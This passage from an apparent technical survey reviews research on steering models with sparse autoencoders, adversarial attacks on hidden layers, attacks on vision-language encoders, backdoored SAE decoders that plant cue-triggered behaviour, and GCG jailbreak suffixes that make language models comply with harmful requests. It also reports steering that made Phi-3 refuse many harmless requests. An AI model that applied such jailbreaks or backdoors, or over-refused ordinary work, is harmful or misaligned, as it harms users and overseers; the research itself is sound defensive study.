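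Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how often such control is possible. They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words, clamped one latent at a time to a high value, and recorded how each word's probability changed. Their score is roughly the sum of the squared changes. It is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

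Of 12,000 latents from layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. Clamping the "dragon" latent, for example, made CLIP answer "dragon" whatever the image showed. An "apache" latent spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Many others had little effect or affected hundreds of words. Even a high-scoring latent could promote unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization".

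About the same proportion of CLIP's own neurons were steerable. A sample of a quarter of the latents gave control over about 550 words, and a sample of a quarter of the neurons gave control over about 50. But the SAE has 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so the latents may control more words just because there are more of them. Testing 12,000 random directions would show whether training the SAE helped.

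### Weakening typographic attacks

Joseph and colleagues also used latents to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which a word written in the image changes CLIP's answer. They wrote misleading words on photographs and selected the latents that this made much more active. They then added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the direction of a selected latent, because overlapping latents might also carry information about the writing. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary.

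They suppressed these latents and tested CLIP on three collections of typographic attacks. They compared the results with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that puts a learned token before each class name.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

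Suppressing the latents improved accuracy on all three collections and lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that the latents carry much of the information that misleads CLIP, and it is stronger than the evidence from making CLIP output "dragon", because the defence has to preserve the correct answer. Used alone, suppression was about as good as Defense-Prefix on two collections and somewhat worse on the third.

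The same approach reduced other mistaken associations, with smaller gains. When CLIP classified celebrities by gender, suppressing latents for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. For birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, suppressing background latents raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%.

### Loss of general ability

Side effects were much larger in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at EleutherAI and Microsoft tried to make the small language model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They looked for latents that were active while the model refused such a request, clamped them one at a time, and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

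They also ran tests unrelated to harmful requests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GSM8k has math word problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
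| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8k accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model scored lower because it answered incorrectly; O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in these tests. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other, and its accuracy fell in every category, including mathematics. A written instruction to consider safety had almost no effect on MMLU and GSM8k scores, but it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to only 69.5%.

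The researchers then clamped a latent for Western philosophy to check whether the damage was specific to refusal. Clamping this latent also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more than clamping the refusal latent did. With this latent clamped, the model generated the claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B also reduced MMLU accuracy, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

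O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the loss of accuracy. Interference and constant clamping are both possible causes. Their SAE normally has 32 active latents out of 24,576, so holding one of them at a high value throughout an answer puts the model in an unusual state. They found that outputs mostly began to change when the clamp was above 10, and by then accuracy was already falling. Steering only when another classifier flags a request would leave most harmless requests unaffected, but it wouldn't make the steering more precise.

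### Comparison with random directions

If any sufficiently large push damages a model, we can infer little about a direction's label from the damage. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found that steering along harmless SAE features disrupted a language model's safety training about as much as steering along random directions.

The result of comparing dictionary directions with random ones depends on how the random directions are chosen. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random may lie mostly along those in which activations hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) uses what it considers a fairer baseline, the difference between two artificial activation vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Such a direction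 has no label but follows the layer's general pattern of variation.

Researchers pushed GPT-2-small's activations along SAE directions, uniformly random directions and directions from a matched baseline, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, averaging over about 2 million tokens. SAE directions always had a larger effect than uniformly random ones. Compared with the matched baseline, they had a larger effect in some SAEs and a smaller one in others. The directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had the most effect. A study that compares SAE directions only with uniformly random ones can therefore make an SAE look better than it is.

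*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a somewhat more favourable result, with the model more sensitive to pushes towards activations assembled from SAE latents than towards random points with a similar distribution to real activations. But the assembled activations didn't behave like real ones unless they reproduced some of the relationships between latents. This may be another reason turning up a single latent causes damage, since in ordinary text its value rises together with others.

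All these comparisons measure how much the output changes, but a direction can also differ from random ones in how it changes the output. A random push might reduce CLIP's accuracy as much as the "dragon" latent does, but it is unlikely to make CLIP answer "dragon" for every image. The best test of a label is therefore to have people use it to predict the new output, and to check that they do so more accurately than for matched random directions. Passing this test still wouldn't prove that training the SAE had found the features the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values edited a model's behaviour about as well as fully trained ones.

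### Latents without a stable effect

Hoang and colleagues asked whether one latent has the same effect on the output in different contexts. They removed a latent wherever it was active, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the scores of all possible next tokens. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k)$$

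$C$ is 1 if every removal changes the scores in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated. A low value can also occur when the changes follow a simpler pattern, such as falling along one line but in opposite directions, so the researchers tested for several such patterns.

The effect of steering along a latent probably depends on what the latent does. A value-like latent stands for a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, while a pointer-like latent takes part in an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A latent used for copying may have no single effect on the output, because copying must raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

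The experiments used three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. Pointer-like latents came from tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating words. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like latents from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

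The table combines the results for the three SAEs. A pointer-like latent counts twice if the researchers selected it for two tasks. The value-like latents are those with at least eight usable contexts.

| Kind of latent | Number | One direction | A few directions | Another clear pattern | Diffuse or unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | 239 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 233 |
| Value-like | 10,632 | 25 | 2,032 | 26 | 8,549 |

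Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like latents changed the output in a single direction. Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few directions, but only about 1 in 400 changed the output in a single direction. A latent can therefore have a clear label and be important to the model without giving an attacker a reliable way to produce a chosen output.

These figures probably understate how much control steering can give. The researchers removed latents, which is usually a smaller change than clamping them at a high value. Very strong steering might have a more uniform effect because it overwhelms the context. Their criteria were also strict, and more than half of the latents in each group fitted none of the patterns, including the diffuse one. All the experiments used one layer of one fairly small model. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found latents that produced the same answer on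 every image, but they clamped these latents far more strongly and in the last layer.

### Tampered sparse autoencoders

A latent's label depends on the SAE's encoder, but steering uses the decoder. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who distributes an SAE can exploit this separation by altering only the decoder. Inserting the altered SAE into an unchanged language model gave the model a hidden behaviour, which in some versions appeared only when the prompt contained a certain cue. The team demonstrated the attack with a harmless behaviour in three language models.

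Because the encoder is unchanged, a given activation vector still switches on the same latents, with the same labels. Several standard measures of SAE quality also hardly changed, although some of the tampered SAEs preserved the model's predictions noticeably less well than the originals. Checking the latents or the usual quality scores is therefore not enough, and users should also compare the model's behaviour with and without the SAE.

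Ahlers and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output. If the user instead adds back the reconstruction error, as in the clamping formula above, and edits no latents, the result is exactly the original activations, even if the decoder is faulty. Tampering could then affect the model only through the directions of the latents that the user edits.

### From activations back to inputs

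Steering can move activations to places that no input reaches. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a version of this for language models. Let $\tilde r$ be a steered activation vector and $r'$ the vector that some other prompt produces without steering. For models with suitably smooth components and randomly initialised weights,

$$P(\tilde r = r') = 0.$$

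The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, and it isn't zero everywhere. Such a function can be zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models and to steering vectors computed from the model's own activations.

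The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is weaker than it may sound. Adding a billionth to one activation would normally also produce a state that no prompt matches, but the model's answer would almost certainly stay the same. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt might produce the same behaviour through different activations, and they leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state. In experiments on three small models, they searched one token at a time for a prompt of the same length that matched the steered state, and found none. The closest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt, even under strong steering, so steering had not imitated a different prompt.

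Successful steering therefore shows that the later layers turn a certain change in activations into a certain output. Showing that an attacker can exploit this through the input requires finding an input that causes a similar change. A useful first step is to record how active the latent becomes on ordinary inputs and to steer only within that range. In the skin cancer study, tinting the pictures red made the classifier miss more melanomas, as the latents had suggested. For the blue jay, the equivalent test would be to remove the blue from the feathers in the photograph and see whether CLIP still changes its answer to Clark's nutcracker.

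## Attacks on hidden layers and their transfer to other models

An attacker who controls only the input can't steer a model, but can search for pixel changes that alter the activations of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) as much as possible. Much of the controlled evidence on transfer between models comes from these attacks. The attacker chooses a layer rather than a concept, so the features the attack disturbs don't need names. Most of these are pixel-level attacks, since the result is usually a faint pattern of noise. They show how much an attack can gain from targeting a hidden layer without using interpretability.

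### Moving one image's activations towards another's

An ordinary attack works on the class scores and often fits quirks of the source model, the one on which the attacker builds it. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, expected hidden features to carry over better, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. Their attack might start with photographs of a dog and a plane. It changes the dog's pixels to minimise

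$$J(x') = \lVert f_L(x_{\text{plane}}) - f_L(x') \rVert_2,$$

where $f_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$. The class scores play no part in the search. For each image, the researchers picked a wrong class at random, then used the example of that class whose activations were furthest from those of the original.

They tested the attacks on a ResNet-50, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. No pixel could change by more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 of 255 brightness steps. The strongest output-layer baseline had won a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50 got wrong and the percentage it put in the attacker's chosen class.

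| Source model | Training images | Wrong: output attack | Wrong: hidden-layer attack | Chosen class: output attack | Chosen class: hidden-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 84.1 | 91.5 | 42.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 37.7 | 55.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 47.8 | 80.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the hidden-layer attack was much better at producing the intended class. On ImageNet, it caused far more errors but almost never produced the intended class. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the direction from an image to a nearby class boundary is similar in the two ImageNet models, but the overall arrangement of the classes differs. An attack on an image of a dog can therefore stop a second model from classifying it correctly without making the model label it a plane.

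These figures are for the best layer, which the researchers found by testing attacks from many layers on ResNet-50 itself, and this favours the hidden-layer attack. However, success varied with depth in much the same way across the models they tested, so an attacker could choose the layer using another model, without querying the target.

### Amplifying an existing perturbation

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, started with an image $x'$ that an ordinary attack had already made from the original $x$. They then searched for a new image $x''$ that moves layer $l$ further in the same direction, by maximising

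$$\big(F_l(x'') - F_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(F_l(x') - F_l(x)\big),$$

where $F_l$ gives the activations at layer $l$. Suppose the ordinary attack moves a two-dimensional layer by (2, 1). A perturbation that moves it by (4, 1) scores 9. One that moves it by (−1, 5) is a larger change, but it scores only 3 because most of it points elsewhere.

Larger changes to the pixels are easier to see, so the attack limits their size. The method works because two equally faint perturbations can change a hidden layer's activations by very different amounts.

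Each baseline attack ran for 20 steps. To make the comparison fair, the new method ran 10 steps of the baseline and then 10 of its own. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after attacks made on ResNet18, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The momentum baseline accumulates gradients over several steps.

| Model tested | Ordinary attack | With hidden-layer steps | Momentum attack | With hidden-layer steps |
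|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |
| ResNet18 (the source) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |

The hidden-layer steps made the attack weaker on the source model and stronger on all the other models, as one would expect if they reduced overfitting to the source. The benefit was 17 to 23 percentage points over the ordinary attack, but only 3 to 7 over the momentum attack.

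The gain was also large on ImageNet, where the output-layer baseline randomly transformed the image at each step. With Inception-v3 as the source, the hidden-layer method reduced accuracy on two related networks from 50.2% to 26.7% and from 54.6% to 29.3%. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) builds on this method by using every step of the first attack as a guide, because the intermediate images may contain more transferable information than the final one.

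### Why middle layers often transfer best

The best layer in ResNet18 was the third of its four main blocks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to three effects that change with depth.

In early layers, the direction of an ordinary perturbation is a poor predictor of what will fool other models. The researchers measured this by making a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks at once and treating its direction as the best one for transfer. The angle between this direction and that of an ordinary perturbation was large in early layers and smaller in deeper ones.

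Moving in one fixed direction is also more effective at later layers. Fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output, so the boundary between two classes is closer to flat and easier to cross in a straight line.

Near the output, however, the source model's boundary becomes flatter than the one many models would share, and in the final layer it is exactly flat. An attack there fits the source model too closely, so it transfers less well to other models.

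The researchers tested parts of this account. When they used the perturbation that fooled all four networks as the guide, transfer improved most in early layers, as predicted. But they made that guide with the same networks on which they measured transfer, so some improvement was certain. In another test, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer declined less towards the output when they put nonlinear steps between the added layers, which supports the third effect more directly.

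Attacking a middle layer is only a rule of thumb. Inkawhich and colleagues found that the best layer was in the middle of VGG19 but deeper in a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. When DenseNet-121 was trained on ImageNet, early and middle layers worked best. Good layers tended to separate the classes well, but the researchers considered none of their explanations conclusive. Huang and colleagues could usually find a nearly optimal layer using only the source model, by choosing the last layer at which their attack produced a peak in the disturbance relative to the original perturbation.

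### A stricter baseline for interpretable attacks

Both methods take their direction from another image or an earlier attack, without anyone having to interpret it, so their large gains in transfer don't depend on interpretability. A feature-level attack may transfer better than PGD for the same reason, if its search happens to produce large changes in hidden layers that models share. To show that describable features help, it would have to transfer better than a hidden-layer attack with the same source model and the same limit on visible change. The generator-made patches that sometimes fooled an unseen ResNet50 were not compared with such an attack.

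A researcher could also use Huang and colleagues' objective to test this directly, by replacing the direction of the earlier perturbation with one from an SAE's dictionary, then with a matched random direction, and comparing how well the three attacks transfer. Li and colleagues did target SAE latents in their search for one-token edits, but they measured transfer to a second model's latents, not to its answers.

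Another way to choose a target is to measure which features matter most to the source model's decision, whether or not anyone can name them, as in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Recent results on sparse attacks, which change only some of the pixels, suggest that the value of targeting important features depends on the rest of the method. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compared a basic attack, TSAA, with an extension that changes pixels only in regions important to the source model. Both attacks trained a generator on ResNet-50 to alter about 10% of each image.

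The restriction raised the mean success rate on five other convolutional networks from 25.2% to 29.2%. Song and Jung then changed the training schedule to raise the penalty for altering pixels when the generator altered too many, and to lower the penalty when it altered too few. With this schedule, the basic attack reached 40.8% and the restricted one only 29.5%. The restriction can exclude better targets, because regions that matter to one model may not matter to another. However, the new schedule made the basic attack slightly worse on two of the five networks.

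### Attacks on the encoders of vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the output of the image encoder (often CLIP's) is a hidden layer of the whole system, so attacking the encoder is a newer form of hidden-layer attack. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes an image to minimise the cosine similarity between its original and altered encoder features. The attack needs the encoder's weights, but not the language model, the user's question or a correct answer.

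The attack is very effective when the target uses the same encoder. The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255, the attack reduced the average CIDEr score of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from 115.5 to 7.1. Extending the search to the language model's hidden states took almost four times as long and barely changed the result.

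The encoder attack also works across tasks on a single model. An output attack optimised for answering questions reduced LLaVA's caption score only to 58.5. An output attack optimised for captions reduced accuracy on the questions from 74.5% to 45.9%, while the encoder attack, which wasn't designed for either task, reduced it to 38.4%. An output attack optimised for the questions reduced it further, to 25.3%.

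An attack's success also depends on which part of the hidden layer it targets. CLIP classifies images using the class token, but LLaVA uses the patch tokens. An attack on the class token left LLaVA with a caption score of 25.5, more than three times the score after an attack on the patch tokens.

Transfer to other encoders is much less reliable. The table combines two of Mei and colleagues' experiments, both again measured by caption scores. FARE and TeCoA are versions of CLIP that other researchers trained to resist attacks. The perturbations could change a pixel by up to 8/255 when transferring between versions of CLIP and up to 16/255 in all other cases.

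| Encoder used to make the attack | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | 114.5 | Not given | Not given | 9.1 | 131.8 |
| Qwen-VL's encoder | 119.4 | Not given | Not given | 128.3 | 19.3 |

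Attacks made on the robust encoders were weaker against ordinary CLIP than attacks made on CLIP itself, but they transferred better to all the other models. Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder doesn't respond to small, fragile patterns, so an attack has to disturb image features more generally. Casper and colleagues had found that using robust networks also made their patches easier to recognise. If the same is true here, recognisable perturbations and good transfer may share a cause without either producing the other. A first check would be to ask people to describe perturbations made on CLIP and on FARE.

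Attacks built using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL had almost no effect on other models. The researchers think these encoders have adapted to their own language models and training data. As evidence, they plotted the features of three encoders in two dimensions, and each encoder's features formed a separate cluster. But each encoder has its own coordinates, so two encoders could represent the same properties and still form separate clusters. The failed transfer is better evidence of a difference than the plot. It also suggests that the reasoning behind the 2019 attacks doesn't always hold, since good performance on similar tasks doesn't guarantee that two models have features the same attack can disturb.

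### Aiming at regions that match a caption

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, looked for a target that differs less between models. They first compared which image patches mattered most to CLIP and to LLaVA, which uses that version of CLIP as its encoder. The top fifths of patches for the two models had an IoU of 0.112, compared with about 0.111 for two randomly chosen fifths, so the patches that mattered most to CLIP did not predict which mattered most to LLaVA. Patches that CLIP matched to a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's top patches, with an IoU of 0.223.

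Their attack therefore starts with a short caption from GPT-4o. A gradient method estimates how much each image patch contributes to CLIP's match between the image and the caption, and the attack permits larger pixel changes where this contribution is high. It then pushes the image's features away from those of both the caption and the original image. An additional term targets the patches that match each noun phrase, such as "a brown dog". The attack is feature-level in the same sense as the one-token edits, because a person can describe what it targets, though not the pixel pattern it adds.

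Zhang and colleagues compared it with two encoder attacks that don't use a caption to choose regions. Attack-Bard pushes features away from their original values, and VT-Attack also disturbs the relations between tokens. All three attacks were built on CLIP. The table gives the percentage of captions that another vision-language model judged not to fit the original image.

| Model tested | Output attack made on BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
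|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26.8 | 25.0 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 31.6 | 41.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 23.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The output attack had a different source model, so the first column isn't a controlled comparison. The encoder attacks also have an advantage on LLaVA because it shares their encoder. On the three models with different encoders, Attack-Bard did no better than the output attack. Just targeting a hidden layer no longer seems to give the large advantage it gave between image classifiers in 2019, though a different source model for the output attack might change this result.

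The caption-based attack beat VT-Attack on these three models by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that a describable target can improve transfer between models, but the two attacks also had different pixel limits. The caption-based attack kept to 8/255 on average over the image and could exceed it in places. If a tenth of the image had half of the total relevance, the formula would let pixels there change by about 34/255. Image-quality scores were similar for the two attacks. Testing whether the caption caused the improvement would require applying equally concentrated limits to regions chosen without it.

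The advantage was also smaller on other tasks, averaging only 2 to 3 percentage points across eight models for classifying images and for answering questions about text in them. The attack may be especially suited to spoiling captions because it is built from a caption, which lists the things a captioning model ought to mention. For tests on commercial models, the researchers strengthened every method with three source encoders and random changes to the input. The caption-based attack then had a success rate on captions of 81.7% on GPT-5.4, compared with 63.7% for VT-Attack, and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 58.5%.

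### Token attacks on a model with an inserted SAE

Dictionaries can also help test what a transferred attack depends on, because an SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ leaves out an error, $e = h - \hat h$. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers inserted an SAE into a language model so that later layers received only $\hat h$. They left the model's weights alone. They used GCG, the token search that Li and colleagues adapted, to find suffixes that made six ordinary models comply with harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the same model with an SAE inserted. The average success rates were:

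| Input | Ordinary model | Model with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| Request plus suffix | 59.4% | 17.5% |

The suffixes raised the attack success rate by 28.5 percentage points in the ordinary models and by 1.5 in the models with an SAE. Sparser SAEs disrupted the attacks more. In Gemma 2 9B, suffixes that worked 77.3% of the time on the ordinary model succeeded 21.2% of the time with an SAE that used about 310 latents at once, 14.4% with 68 and 0.9% with 11. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate also fell as the SAEs became sparser, but only from 2.3% to 0.5%. The SAE's position also mattered. With the SAE at layer 35, near the end of Gemma, 51.4% of the attacks still succeeded.

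One interpretation is that the attacks depend partly on $e$, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't capture. A sparser SAE generally leaves more of the activations in $e$, so removing $e$ would remove more of the attack. If this interpretation is correct, an attack restricted to the dictionary's features would lack something that makes token attacks work, and an explanation based on those features would be incomplete.

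General damage to the model is another possible cause. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, success fell from 29.6% to 1.8% even for requests without a suffix. A damaged model may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful ones, and the paper reports no test of general ability. But damage can't easily explain the results in Llama 3.1 8B, where the SAE increased compliance with plain requests from 18.8% to 26.1% while reducing the success of the suffixes from 49.5% to 22.5%.

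The suffixes may also be fragile. GCG fits them closely to one model, so any change to the activations might break them, and a sparser SAE makes a larger change. Adding random errors to the activations, of the same size as the SAE's, would test this. A third possibility is that the SAE reconstructs the suffixes badly because it was trained on ordinary text and the suffixes are gibberish. Its dictionary would then lack information that one trained on more unusual text might include.

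The researchers propose that the SAE is a bottleneck that makes suffixes harder to find. With the SAE in place, gradients varied less from step to step and the search ended with a higher loss. This helps explain why new suffixes optimised through the SAE succeeded only 23.2% of the time. It can't explain why suffixes already optimised on the ordinary model stopped working, since they weren't optimised any further.

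They also argue that attacks transfer because they activate a shared set of latents. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU) and found an average of 0.36 between suffixes from different source models, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random texts. But random texts overlapped with one another by 0.33. Texts of the same kind evidently share many latents whether or not they are attacks, so the measurement doesn't identify latents responsible for transfer.

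A better test would be to add the error $e$ back only at selected tokens. If the attack worked again when $e$ was restored only at the suffix's tokens, but not when it was restored at an equal number of other tokens, then the attack would depend on the part of the suffix's activations that the dictionary does not capture.

Results on transfer to different models give less support to the idea that an SAE blocks what models share. GCG suffixes had a median success rate of 8.8% on other ordinary models and 7.5% on models with an SAE, with overlapping confidence intervals. BEAST, a token search that doesn't use gradients, showed a clearer drop, from 15.3% to 8.2%.

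Suffixes optimised through an SAE can only work through changes that the SAE's dictionary can represent. If such changes were more common across models, these suffixes should transfer better to ordinary models than suffixes optimised without an SAE. With GCG they did, at 12.7% compared with 8.8%, but the 12.7% includes easier cases in which the target was the source model without its SAE. With BEAST they transferred less well, at 11.9% compared with 15.3%, even though the 11.9% also includes these easier cases.

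## Perturbations predicted from interference between features

Attacks on hidden layers can transfer to other models, but this doesn't explain why one particular set of small changes fools a network. Interference between overlapping feature directions may be the reason, because an attacker could use it to change a prediction through features that seem irrelevant. Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea on networks simple enough for them to calculate the best attack from the feature directions, then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

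### The best perturbation of a linear network

In their synthetic task, each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct answer is the class with the largest total. The network compresses the list $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then computes a score for each class $c$:

$$h = Ex, \qquad z_c = w_c^\top h$$

$E$ is the encoder matrix and $w_c$ is the direction of class $c$. There are fewer dimensions than classes, so some directions must overlap, but the networks still answered more than 95% of inputs correctly. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer stayed the same.

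Suppose an attacker wants to turn source class $s$ into target class $t$ with a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation that raises the margin $z_t - z_s$ the most is

$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = E^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

The proof is short. Adding $\delta$ to the input moves $h$ by $E\delta$, so the margin changes by

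$$(w_t-w_s)^\top E\delta = g^\top\delta \le \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\lVert g\rVert.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Both become equalities when $\delta$ points along $g$ and has length $\epsilon$. If $g$ is zero, no perturbation changes the margin.

The attacker takes the difference between the two class directions and uses the encoder's transpose to convert it into changes to the input. The result covers only one pair of classes, so a third class may still score higher than both.

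In the trained networks, the encoder's direction for each piece of evidence closely matched the direction of its class. The best change to the evidence for class $c$ is then proportional to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$, which measures how much more the direction of class $c$ overlaps with the target's direction than with the source's.

### Five directions in a plane

Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with directions of length one spaced 72 degrees apart, and each class has one input. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31, and all other pairs have an overlap of −0.81. To move class 1 to its neighbour class 2, the five inputs should change in proportion to

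$$g = (-0.69,\ 0.69,\ 1.12,\ 0,\ -1.12).$$

Class 3, for example, has an overlap of 0.31 with class 2 and −0.81 with class 1, a difference of 1.12. The largest changes are therefore in classes 3 and 5, which are neither the source nor the target.

The best attack gains 1.86 of margin per unit of perturbation. An attack that changes only inputs 1 and 2, the change a person would expect, gains 0.98. For an input that clearly belongs to class 1, the table shows the smallest change of each kind that makes the network score classes 1 and 2 equally.

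| Evidence for | Original | Best attack | Only 1 and 2 changed | Only 3 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Class 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Class 3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Class 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Class 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Length of the perturbation | – | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The best attack and the attack on inputs 1 and 2 give exactly the same $h$, so nothing after the encoder can distinguish them. After the best attack, however, class 1 still has by far the most evidence, and a slightly larger perturbation produces a wrong answer. When only inputs 1 and 2 change, the evidence for the two classes is equal, and a larger change makes class 2 the correct answer, so the result isn't an adversarial example.

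Changing only input 3 fools the network, and a person can describe the change. Adding evidence for class 3 makes the network mistake class 1 for class 2, much as the traffic light made a bee look like a fly. Changing input 3 alone gains 1.12 per unit, about 60% of the maximum.

Limiting an attack to changes a person can describe weakens it much more in a large network. Suppose 50,000 directions are spread evenly over 500 dimensions and each has its own input. By the same calculation, the best attack gains about ten times as much per unit of length as changing only the source and target features. About 99% of its squared length falls on the other features, each of which changes very little. An attacker who uses a single object has to compensate by making that object's feature very strong, which may be why copy/paste attacks are so visible.

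### Tests in the synthetic networks

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine similarity of zero.

This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the margin is exactly $g$, whether or not the class directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that the attack formula doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, matched the formula less closely, with a similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes.

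Experiments that changed the amount of overlap are more informative:

- When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.
- With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Having more classes also makes the task harder, which may explain part of the fall.
- When the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes left its inputs unchanged.

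These results show that overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, though Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is necessary. The results also show that the number of dimensions doesn't determine the attack. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions in a plane and class 3 lies halfway between them. Class 3 overlaps equally with both, so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change class 3's input. If class 3 instead points 45 degrees from class 1 on the side away from class 2, its input changes more than any other.

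### Vision transformers

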